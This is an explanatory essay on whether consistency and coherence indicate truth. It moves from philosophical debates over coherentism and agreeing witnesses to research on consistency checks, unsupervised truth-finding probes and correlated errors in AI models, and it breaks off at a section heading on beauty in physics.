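A contradiction between two statements proves that at least one of them is false, even if we have checked neither. If a man tells the police that he has never been to Lisbon, and later that he lost his passport there, we know that he has said something untrue, though we don't know which statement to reject. Consistency does not prove that statements are true, because a man whose statements never conflict may be honest or may have planned his lies well.

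Consistency can be weak evidence that a story is true. True statements never contradict each other, so every entirely true story is consistent. Suppose 30% of stories that contain a falsehood also contain a contradiction. The other 70% are consistent, so the likelihood ratio of consistency is 1/0.7, or about 1.4. This ratio gets closer to 1 if liars remove contradictions before they speak.

Coherence looks like better evidence, because coherent claims support each other. Coherentists hold that only coherence with other beliefs can justify a belief. They hope to escape an endless regress in which each belief needs another belief as its reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes Laurence BonJour's 1985 solution. BonJour held that coherence justifies a person's whole system of beliefs, and justifies single beliefs only as parts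 of that system. He denied that justification passes along a chain from one belief to the next.

### The isolation objection

Fairy tales can be very coherent. Cinderella runs away from the ball because the magic ends at midnight, and she loses a slipper that fits nobody else, which is how the prince finds her. Each event helps explain the others, but we don't take this as evidence that any of them happened. As Olsson (2002) points out in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, a well-composed novel may be far more coherent than reality.

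Coherence is a relation among claims, so a set of claims can be coherent without any connection to the world. Philosophers call this the isolation objection. A writer could change Cinderella so that the slipper fits a stepsister, and adjust the rest of the plot to match. The two versions would be equally coherent, but they can't both be true. If ten equally coherent stories all exclude each other, their probabilities add up to no more than 100%, so their average probability is at most 10%.

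BonJour tried to connect coherent beliefs with the world through "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, which a person acquires without inferring them from anything, as when she looks out of the window and finds herself believing that it is raining. His Observation Requirement is that a system of beliefs must contain laws according to which a reasonable variety of spontaneous beliefs are highly reliable. A person can't choose which spontaneous beliefs she will have, so any of them might conflict with the rest of her system. BonJour argued that if the system nevertheless stays coherent and stable over a long period, its beliefs are probably true. The story of Cinderella does not meet the Observation Requirement, because no future observation could conflict with it.

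Olsson suspects that in BonJour's theory the Observation Requirement provides all the justification and coherence provides none. A long and orderly dream would also give the dreamer spontaneous beliefs that fit together. To rule this out, BonJour needed a reason to think that spontaneous beliefs cohere because they are true, and he thought an example about witnesses gave him one.

### Witnesses who agree

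In 1946, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis discussed an example in which several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. A false witness could have told any of a great many stories, so the witnesses are unlikely to agree unless they are telling the truth.

Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is Smith. Each witness has a 0.3 probability of knowing who committed the crime. A witness who knows names the culprit, and a witness who doesn't know names one of the ten at random. If Smith is guilty, a witness names him with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.37. If he is innocent, the probability is 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.07. Each independent report naming Smith therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.37/0.07, or about 5.3, and multiplies the odds of his guilt by that number. The table also gives the results for a hundred suspects.

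| Independent reports naming Smith | Probability of guilt, ten suspects | Probability of guilt, a hundred suspects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% |
| One | 37% | 31% |
| Two | 76% | 95% |
| Three | 94% | 99.9% |

With ten suspects, Smith is probably innocent after one report naming him and probably guilty after two. With a hundred suspects, a second report makes an even greater difference, because two people guessing would very rarely pick the same name.

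These results depend on the witnesses being independent. If the second witness repeats what the first one said, the second report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 37%. If the second witness copies half the time and otherwise reports independently, the probability rises only to 43%.

Witnesses may not be independent even if they have never met. Suppose that everyone who doesn't know the culprit repeats a name from the same newspaper, which picked it at random. The probability that Smith is guilty is then 37% after one report naming him, but only 29% after two. People who rely on the newspaper always agree, so agreement suggests that both witnesses relied on it. Agreement between two AI models could mislead us similarly if both learned the same error from the same text.

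Independent reports can still be correlated. In the original example, a witness has a 10% probability of naming Smith, and this rises to about 18% once another witness has named him, because Smith is then more likely to be guilty. Olsson therefore defines independence as conditional independence, which means that once we know whether Smith is guilty, one witness's report does not change the probability of the other's.

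The witnesses must also have some credibility. If none of them knows anything, each names Smith with probability 0.1 whether or not he is guilty. His probability of guilt then stays at 10%, whether two witnesses agree on him or twenty do. Twenty guessers are very unlikely to all name Smith, but their agreement is equally unlikely whether he is guilty or innocent.

### Can coherence create credibility?

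Lewis accepted that each report needs some credibility of its own. BonJour thought Lewis's example showed the opposite. He argued that if independent witnesses agree enough, the only available explanation is that they are telling the truth, even if we know that they are all habitual liars.

In 1997 Michael Huemer proved that if two conditionally independent witnesses make the same claim, and neither report alone would raise the claim's probability, then both together cannot raise it either. Olsson extended the proof to witnesses whose claims differ but fit together, such as that Robert owns a gun and that he is a professional criminal. The extension matters because most coherence is of this looser kind. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, quotes an example of it from the philosopher James van Cleve, in which someone remembers a commotion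 and the smell of a skunk in the night and then finds the garbage can knocked over.

BonJour's claim about liars is more plausible than these proofs suggest, because most liars have some credibility in Lewis's sense. Suppose each witness lies 80% of the time and, when lying, names one of the nine innocent suspects at random. Each witness then names Smith 20% of the time if he is guilty, but only about 9% of the time if he is innocent. One report more than doubles the odds of his guilt, and four agreeing reports make his guilt 74% probable. A report would be no evidence either way only if the witness lied 90% of the time. If the witnesses always lied, a single report naming Smith would prove him innocent.

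Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, suggests that BonJour and Lewis may have meant different things by credibility. He reads BonJour as calling a report credible only if it makes its content more likely than not, and on this reading both BonJour and Lewis were right. By that standard, a witness who raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 10% to 37% has no credibility, yet two such witnesses together raise it to 76%.

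### Adding a belief that fits

In 1994 the philosophers Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that making a set of beliefs more coherent often makes it less likely to be true. In their example, a detective has strong evidence that a Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness reported seeing him 200 miles away at the time. She then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the witness mistook for him. Believing in the twin makes her beliefs more coherent because it explains the witness's report. But she now has more beliefs, so there are more ways for at least one of them to be false.

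Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that this comparison leaves out the evidence. The detective found evidence for the belief she added, and that evidence may also support her other beliefs. We should therefore compare the probability of the original set given the original evidence with the probability of the larger set given all the evidence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the dispute with a simpler example. Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety cannot fly. These claims fit together badly until Rick says that Tweety is a penguin. Suppose that Tweety is one of 100,000 animals, and that each speaker has a 90% chance of making their claim if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The table shows how many of the animals would get each combination of reports on average.

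| Kind of animal | Number | Jane says "bird" and Carl says "can't fly" | Rick also says "penguin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins | 1,000 | 810 | 729 |
| Other flightless birds | 1,000 | 810 | 81 |
| Flying birds | 48,000 | 4,320 | 432 |
| Flightless animals that are not birds | 45,000 | 4,050 | 405 |
| Flying animals that are not birds | 5,000 | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 100,000 | 10,040 | 1,652 |

After Jane and Carl speak, the probability that both are right is 1,620/10,040, or 16%. After Rick speaks too, the probability that all three are right is 729/1,652, or 44%. The larger set of claims is more coherent and also more likely to be entirely true.

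The result would be different if Rick were guessing, and so were equally likely to say "penguin" whatever Tweety was. All three claims would then have an 8% probability (810/10,040) of being true together, half the probability that Jane's and Carl's claims are both true. Klein and Warfield's argument does apply here. A detective who merely imagines a twin removes the conflict in her account but makes the whole account less likely to be true.

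### Why no measure of coherence always tracks truth

Bovens and Olsson's reply shows that more coherent beliefs can be more probable. Coherentists would like to say that they always are, other things being equal, and testing this requires a measure of coherence. Lewis called a set of claims coherent if each one is more probable given all the others. Olsson shows that this definition is too broad. Suppose all students and nobody else like parties, all people in their eighties and nobody else watch birds, and very few students are in their eighties. The claims that a suspect is a student, likes parties, is in their eighties and watches birds then satisfy Lewis's definition, though the first two claims hardly fit with the last two.

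Two simple measures for a pair of claims are:

overlap = P(both are true) / P(at least one is true)

Shogenji's measure = P(both are true) / (P(one is true) × P(the other is true))

The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji proposed the second formula in 1999. If two witnesses both name Smith, the overlap is 1 however many suspects there are. Shogenji's measure is 10 if there are ten equally likely suspects and 2 if there are only two, so it scores agreement higher when it is less likely to happen by chance.

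Reports that overlap more are not always more likely to be true. In one of Olsson's examples, two people watch the throw of a die and both report a one. In another, a hundred people watch, and 99 report a one while the last reports "a one or a two". The hundred reports overlap less than the two do, but they give us much better reason to believe that the die showed a one.

Olsson, and separately Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, proved that every measure of coherence has exceptions, even in conditions that should favour coherence. They assumed that the sources are conditionally independent and that each is somewhat credible but not infallible. They also assumed that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims and their combinations, not on who made the claims. When comparing two sets of claims, they required the sources to be equally reliable in both, and Bovens and Hartmann also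 gave both sets the same prior probability of being entirely true.

Olsson's proof uses two witnesses who agree. In the example of Smith, we can change the number of suspects and how often the witnesses know the culprit. Once both witnesses have named Smith, he is guilty with these probabilities:

| | Ten suspects | Two suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Each witness has a 50% chance of knowing | 93% | 90% |
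| Each witness has a 10% chance of knowing | 33% | 60% |

Having more suspects makes accidental agreement rarer, but it also makes Smith's guilt less probable to begin with. Which effect is larger depends on how much the witnesses know. A measure that gives a higher coherence score when there are ten suspects than when there are fewer, as Shogenji's does, ranks the cases wrongly when the witnesses know little, and one that gives a lower score ranks them wrongly when they know more. A measure such as overlap avoids both mistakes only because it gives the same score whenever two witnesses agree.

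Bovens and Hartmann's proof uses sets of three claims with equal priors, so it avoids the objection that Smith's guilt had different priors in the two cases. The invented figures below show how the proof works. Each row divides 100 equally likely possibilities by how many of a story's three claims are false. A weak source is half as likely to make its claim if the claim is false as if it is true, and a strong source is a tenth as likely.

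| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | All true, weak sources | All true, strong sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 10 | 15 | 0 | 75 | 37% | 86% |
| Story B | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 31% | 92% |

Strong sources would rarely make two or three false claims, so the main danger is a single false claim. Only Story A could be wrong in this way, which gives Story B the advantage. With weak sources, several claims might also be false. Three false reports are less likely than two, and this now favors Story A. A story's coherence is supposed to be the same however strong its sources are, so no ranking of the two stories by coherence can be right in both cases.

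Bovens and Hartmann (2005), in *Why There Cannot Be a Single Probabilistic Measure of Coherence*, conclude that describing coherence takes several numbers. Angere (2007), however, argues in *The defeasible nature of coherentist justification* that coherence can indicate probability, though not infallibly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Angere found in computer simulations that, by almost all the established measures, a more coherent set of claims is usually also more probable. We don't know whether the simulated sets resemble the ones people have to judge.

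### Replies to the impossibility results

In *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, Meijs and Douven (2007) set out several ways for coherentists to resist these results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them among the critics who question which factors the proofs hold equal. Huemer makes the same objection in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, a summary of his 2011 paper. He argues that each claim in one set should have the same prior as the corresponding claim in the other. The two stories in the table don't meet this condition. If the claims within each story are equally probable, each has a prior of 20% in Story A and 40% in Story B.

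Huemer's condition prevents the order from reversing for sets of three claims, but with four claims it can still reverse. We can construct two stories that satisfy all his conditions, where the first is more probable than the second with strong sources (96% against 93%) but less probable with weak ones (42% against 43%). Olsson objects that fixing the prior of each claim also limits how coherent the claims can be. If two claims each have a prior of 50%, their score on Shogenji's measure cannot be higher than 2. The encyclopedia adds that if we hold enough things equal, coherence will be truth-conducive by definition.

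Huemer also denies that coherence depends only on what the sources say. If one witness repeats a claim, we learn nothing new, but if two witnesses make it independently, we have an impressive case of coherence, even though the content is the same. This fairly describes how people use the word "coherence". But a defender of the proofs can say that the two cases differ in independence rather than coherence, and the proofs already assume independent sources.

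His most radical objection is to conditional independence, which he had assumed in his own 1997 proof. Suppose that a claim has a prior of 50%, and that each of two witnesses asserts it half the time whether it is true or false. If the claim is true, the witnesses both assert it or both stay silent 80% of the time. If it is false, they do so only 20% of the time. One report by itself leaves the probability at 50%, but two reports raise it to 80%, so coherence seems to have created credibility that neither report has by itself.

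However, the claim also becomes 80% probable if both witnesses stay silent. Huemer thinks coherentists would not want this result, so he redefines what it means for a single report to count for nothing. On his definition, the probability must stay the same when one witness asserts the claim and the other does not. But suppose we have heard only one witness, who asserts the claim. If the other agrees, the probability will go up, and if not, it will return to where it started. The first report must therefore already have raised it a little, which is the credibility that Lewis required. Huemer's reply may save coherentism from a formal refutation, but it doesn't show that coherence can do without credible sources. He still finds coherentism implausible. In his 2006 review of Olsson's book *Against Coherence*, he had remarked that it is unclear how a coherentist could justify giving up conditional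 independence in this way.

*Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Duddy, 2013) shows that the proofs about individually worthless reports do not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. If two people each mention, unprompted, that the thief wore a green scarf, they probably both saw something. Their reports are connected through the scarf as well as through the thief's identity.

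Roche accepts the proofs about witnesses but rejects the further assumption that coherentists need coherence to indicate truth even when beliefs have no credibility at all. He suggests a fairer test, in which we don't know whether a person's ways of forming beliefs are reliable. If each witness is as likely to be a consistent truth-teller as a consistent liar, and there are ten suspects, one report naming Smith makes his guilt 50% probable and a second makes it 90%.

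Olsson thinks allowing such credibility would mean abandoning BonJour's theory. Roche answers that credibility is different from justification. Suppose a man called Norman is reliably clairvoyant but has no evidence that he is, and his clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York City. His belief makes it more probable that the President is there, but a coherentist can still deny that the belief is justified. If Roche is right, people can have justified beliefs without knowing that their sources are credible, but coherence still indicates truth only if the sources are in fact credible.

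In *Coherence & Confirmation*, Poston (2021) questions whether reports that count for nothing at first must still count for nothing once we notice that they cohere. One night he saw a curious shadow in his young son's bedroom and dismissed it. A day later the boy said something like "snake", and a few days after that his six-year-old sister, who often played make-believe, said she saw a snake too. Poston searched the room and found one. He says none of these events made a snake seem more likely until he noticed how they fitted together.

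Poston compares this to tossing a coin whose fairness we take for granted. One head is no evidence of bias, but after 723 heads in 1,000 tosses we should stop taking it for granted that the coin is fair. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't represent this change if we initially gave fairness a probability of 100%, so he adopts a rule that lets people revise such assumptions.

We can explain the snake example without a new rule. Suppose the prior probability of a snake in the house was 1 in 1,000 and each event was ten times as likely with a snake as without one. The first event would raise the probability to about 1%, a change a parent could easily miss, and all three together would raise it to about 50%. Poston replies that a rational person may respond to each event this way but doesn't have to. Even on his account, the three events became evidence only when he stopped treating them as unrelated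 to snakes.

Other coherentists think that probability is the wrong framework. In the philosopher Paul Thagard's account, hypotheses cohere with the evidence they explain and compete with rival explanations, and we should accept the combination that satisfies most of these constraints. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, uses Thagard's model to examine the impossibility results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Poston argues that BonJour's claim is provably false only within probability theory. But Thagard's principles give descriptions of observations some acceptability apart from coherence, so he doesn't try to derive credibility from coherence alone either.

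### What coherence requires

None of these replies shows that we can trust a coherent set of claims regardless of where they came from. Each source needs some credibility, and the sources need to be at least partly independent. If a detective finds a suspect's fingerprints on the safe, his blood on the window and the cash in his flat, the agreement between these findings is evidence against him because each could easily have come out differently. A novelist could invent the same three findings, but they would agree only because the novelist chose them to fit.

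Independence is especially hard to get within one mind. Someone who develops a theory over several years will tend to keep the ideas that fit and change the ones that don't, so much of the theory's coherence will come from this editing. Memories also influence each other. A person who remembers, rightly or wrongly, that a party took place in summer is more likely to "remember" sitting outside. Consistent answers from a single AI system raise the same difficulty.

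We also need some idea of how credible the sources are. Two independent reports naming Smith make his guilt 76% probable if each witness has a 30% chance of knowing the culprit, but only 33% probable if the chance is 10%. When nobody can check the claims, we may still learn about the sources' credibility from how often they agree. If witnesses guess at random among ten suspects, two of them will agree in about 10% of cases. If they are independent and each has a 30% chance of knowing, they will agree in about 18%. Over several hundred cases, we could notice the difference without learning who was guilty. But two witnesses who know nothing and repeat the same newspaper story will agree every time, so we would still have to find out how they got their information.

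## Consistency checks on AI systems whose answers cannot be graded

The best chess programs play so well that no person can reliably judge their individual moves, although we can see that the programs win. The same problem arises whenever an AI system answers questions that people can't answer themselves. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes asking the system several related questions and testing whether its answers obey a rule that people understand. For example, if a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives a lower figure, we know before the tournament starts that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

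### Tests on chess, forecasts and legal judgments

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Leela rates each position on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Some changes to a position should not affect its rating. If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change who ought to win. Neither can rotating the board, if there are no pawns and neither player can castle. The table shows how often Leela's rating changed anyway.

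| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating changed by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

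Large changes were rare, but some were serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0% because White now had an opportunity for checkmate. Testers also found more failures when they searched for them deliberately. A program that kept altering positions to make Leela's ratings disagree found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did.

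Fluri and colleagues tested the forecasts of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They scored each violation of a rule from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2. For an event and its opposite, a score above 0.2 means the two probabilities add up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

| Rule | Violations above 0.2, GPT-3.5-turbo | Violations above 0.2, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
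| Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts of sports records and running totals move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' theorem | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Improving a model's performance on one rule did not fix the others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, violations of the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

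For a legal test on bail decisions, the researchers wrote ten altered versions of each of 1,560 real suspects' records, making the criminal record clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail on the real record but granted it on a worse one. Another model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. When the researchers reworded the fact it gave the most weight, half of its "no violation" predictions changed.

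Consistency checks can expose mistakes, but a model can pass them and still be wrong. For example, a model that refused bail to everyone would pass a check for whether it favours suspects with worse records, because it would treat every suspect the same.

### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

Forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened, so researchers can check whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ten consistency rules. It measured inconsistency partly by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so a lower score is better.

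Models with fewer violations tended to have better Brier scores. The overall correlation was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the set of questions and the measure of inconsistency. But some rules were much more informative than others. On the betting measure, violations of a rule about conditional probabilities had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 with the Brier score on the two sets of questions. For the rule about an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the second set the models that broke this rule more tended to be more accurate.

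Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a stronger relationship between coherence and accuracy among 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model for the probability that a stock's return the next day would fall within various ranges. In one case, the forecasts for two neighbouring ranges were 40% and 38.33%, but the forecast for the combined range was 81.67%. At prices matching those forecasts, someone who bought a bet paying one dollar on each separate range and sold one on the combined range would gain about 3 cents whatever the stock did. When Andrews and Sarkar ranked the models by coherence and by accuracy, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. However, the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence, and the stock prices may have been in several models' training data.

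These correlations compare whole models. They suggest that the more consistent of two forecasters is probably the better one, but we can't use them to decide which of its forecasts to believe. They might also stop holding if developers began to select models for consistency. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. A very cautious model can also avoid contradictions by never committing itself, which *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) calls "vacuous coherence". Answering 50% to every question satisfies seven of the ten rules that Paleka and colleagues used.

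Removing a contradiction improves a set of forecasts, but perhaps only slightly. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two election candidates a 60% chance, and one of them must win. The squared errors will add up to 0.52 (0.16 + 0.36) whichever candidate wins. Changing both forecasts to 50% reduces the total to 0.50, again whichever candidate wins. Forecasts of 90% and 10% are just as consistent, but their total is 0.02 if the favourite wins and 1.62 if the favourite loses. The forecaster needs to know something about the candidates to choose well between consistent forecasts.

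Paleka and colleagues tried adjusting a model's forecasts to remove contradictions and found no reliable gain in accuracy. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read the reasoning behind a GPT-5.1 forecaster's answers to related questions and revise the answers together. This reduced inconsistency by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. A language model without this training produced perfectly consistent forecasts, but its Brier score was 4% worse than the original forecaster's. The trained model learned from the outcomes of past events as well as from contradictions, so consistency alone can't explain its gain in accuracy.

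Training for accuracy can also make a model more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model on the outcomes of events. This reduced the profit a bettor could make from contradictions in the model's forecasts by 15%, although its forecasts for events and their opposites became less consistent.

### Agreement between repeated answers

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. In a method called self-consistency, a developer collects many answers and takes the most common one. Developers also use the share of answers that agree as a measure of confidence.

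This is straightforward for multiple-choice questions, but free-text answers can differ in wording and still mean the same thing. Semantic entropy deals with this by first grouping the answers by meaning, so that "Oslo" and "It's Oslo" belong together. If p is the share of answers in a group, then

semantic entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all the groups)

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. If eight mean one thing and two mean another, the entropy is 0.50, and if all ten mean different things, it is 2.30. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing.

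Neither measure can detect an error that the model repeats every time. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, collecting more answers makes it more likely that most of them are wrong.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how common this is. In a graduate computing course, 53 participants put difficult science and mathematics questions to three versions of GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. They asked each question 50 times and collected 265,000 answers. Agreement correlated positively but weakly with correctness (0.20 to 0.59). The full-size GPT-4.1 was the most consistent version. At least 80% of its answers agreed on 77% of the science results, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, the figure was 28% when participants asked it to reason step by step.

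Ding's figures imply that agreement of at least 80% has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 for the full-size model and 1.9 for the smaller one. The full-size model reached that level of self-agreement almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

Many of these errors also persisted when different people asked the question in their own way. On 28% of the science questions, every participant who tested the full-size model found it confidently wrong. Ding shuffled the multiple-choice options and found that some of the agreement came from their order. Changing a question can therefore expose problems that repeating it cannot. Andrews and Sarkar similarly found that 95% of one model's forecasts were identical in all five runs, even though its forecasts for related events contradicted each other. Its forecasts became less coherent when the question included irrelevant remarks, such as "My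 phone battery is at 70%, by the way."

### Looking for truth inside the model

A model may give a false answer even though its internal activity contains information about the true one. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to recover that information without using any correct answers, through a method they called contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

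The researchers turned each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They ran both texts through the model and recorded its hidden states, which are lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. The most obvious difference between the two states comes from one text ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, the researchers subtracted the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state.

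They then trained a probe, a simple formula that converts a hidden state into a number between 0 and 1. They treated this number as the probability that the text is true. If p is the probe's output for "Yes" and q is its output for "No", training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

loss = (p + q − 1)² + (the smaller of p and q)²

The first term penalises the probe if the two probabilities don't add up to 1. The second prevents it from satisfying the first by always answering 0.5. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of only 0.01, compared with 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.45 for 0.9 and 0.9. Outputs of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same loss as 0.9 and 0.1, so the loss can't determine whether a high output means "true" or "false". In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy.

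The probe was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt reduced one model's direct accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but it did not reduce the probe's accuracy.

The method depends on the assumption that few features other than truth behave consistently when a statement is negated. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of a question can do so. For example, a probe could output 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" when a question has an even number of words, and the reverse when the number is odd. Its two outputs would always add up to 1 and one of them would always be 0, so its loss would be zero. There are 2^1,000 ways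 to label 1,000 questions "yes" or "no", and all of them can achieve zero loss, although only one is entirely correct.

The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and trained probes to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probes' accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance, and many instead distinguished the two added words perfectly. In a more realistic test, the researchers inserted a statement of whether someone called Alice thought the review was positive. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion rather than the review's.

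Newer work has found similar problems. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested contrast-consistent search and several related methods on Llama 3.1 models. The methods had to identify which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. In another test, the task was to identify which political statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that a probe fitted only while a model is complying with its instructions can't distinguish the truth from the answer the instructions prescribe.

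### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization, uses a model to label a set of claims as true or false, and looks for labels that predict one another and don't contradict each other. To measure how well the labels predict one another, the researchers hide each label in turn, calculate its probability under the model given all the other labelled claims, and add up the logarithms of these probabilities. The overall score is this total multiplied by a constant, minus the number of contradictions.

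Suppose the claims are "honesty is more harmless than lying", "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", and the reverse of each. Each claim contradicts its reverse, so exactly one of the two must be true. That leaves four ways to label the claims. The labelling that favours honesty and correct code scores well because both choices fit the model's concept of harmlessness, so each helps to predict the other.

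There are too many combinations of labels to try them all, so the search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that improve the score and sometimes keeps one that doesn't. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels. The table compares its accuracy with the accuracy from training on labels from an answer key or from people.

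| Task | Model's own labels | Labels from outside | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) | 67.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers) | 53.0% |
| Guessing the gender of a blog's author | 79.7% | 80.5% (answer key) | not tested |

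Human judges were right only 60% of the time on the last task, so the method recovered an ability that the judges lacked. Wen and colleagues also used it to help train an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding, where the researchers suspect the human labels were better.

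The method's labels were no better than chance when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing in the model's concept of a good poem implied that preference.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theory of why such methods can work. It defines coherence as the joint probability that a pretrained model gives to a set of answers, so the most coherent set is also the one with the shortest description, given that model. Coherence is then a form of simplicity, with the pretrained model as the prior. So Wen's method is free of labels only in a limited sense, because the model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing. If that writing contains a widespread misconception, labels that follow the misconception may predict one another very well.

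Canavan and colleagues tested a method that needs less computation than Wen's and had produced labels of similar accuracy, and found that it too could follow the wrong feature. All the methods they tested also assigned about as much confidence to labels on political value judgments, which have no agreed answer, as to labels on mathematics. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed, since people most need these methods when they have no answers to check against.

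### When different models make the same mistake

Asking several models helps catch errors that one model repeats, but only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

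A benchmark on Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If a question had three wrong options and the models picked among them at random, two models that got it wrong would match only a third of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the votes did not show which one. Without an answer key, no one could have identified the best single model and used it instead of the vote.

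Models may share an error because they learned from the same text, or because one wrong option is especially easy to mistake for the right one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to separate these causes by comparing how often two models share a wrong answer with how often other models choose that answer to the same question. In either case, agreement between the models is weaker evidence that their answer is correct.

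Shared errors can make agreement between models much weaker evidence. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of questions with four options. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, both are right on 49% of questions and both give the same wrong answer on 3%, so an answer they agree on is 94% likely to be right. Now suppose both are wrong on 20% of questions and choose the same wrong option in 87% of those cases. Both are then right on 60% of questions and share a wrong answer on about 17%, so an answer they agree on is only 78% likely to be right. The second model's agreement raises the probability by 8 percentage points instead of 24.

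## The record of beauty as a guide in physics and mathematics

Researchers could test consistency in AI models because they had correct answers to compare with the models' own, but a physicist who trusts a theory for its beauty may have to wait decades to learn whether it is correct. Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, was famous for trusting beauty. McAllister (1996), in *Beauty and Revolution in Science*, quotes him as saying that even if observations clearly disagreed with general relativity, physicists should not consider the theory wrong, because anything so beautiful had to be substantially correct.

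### How success shapes taste

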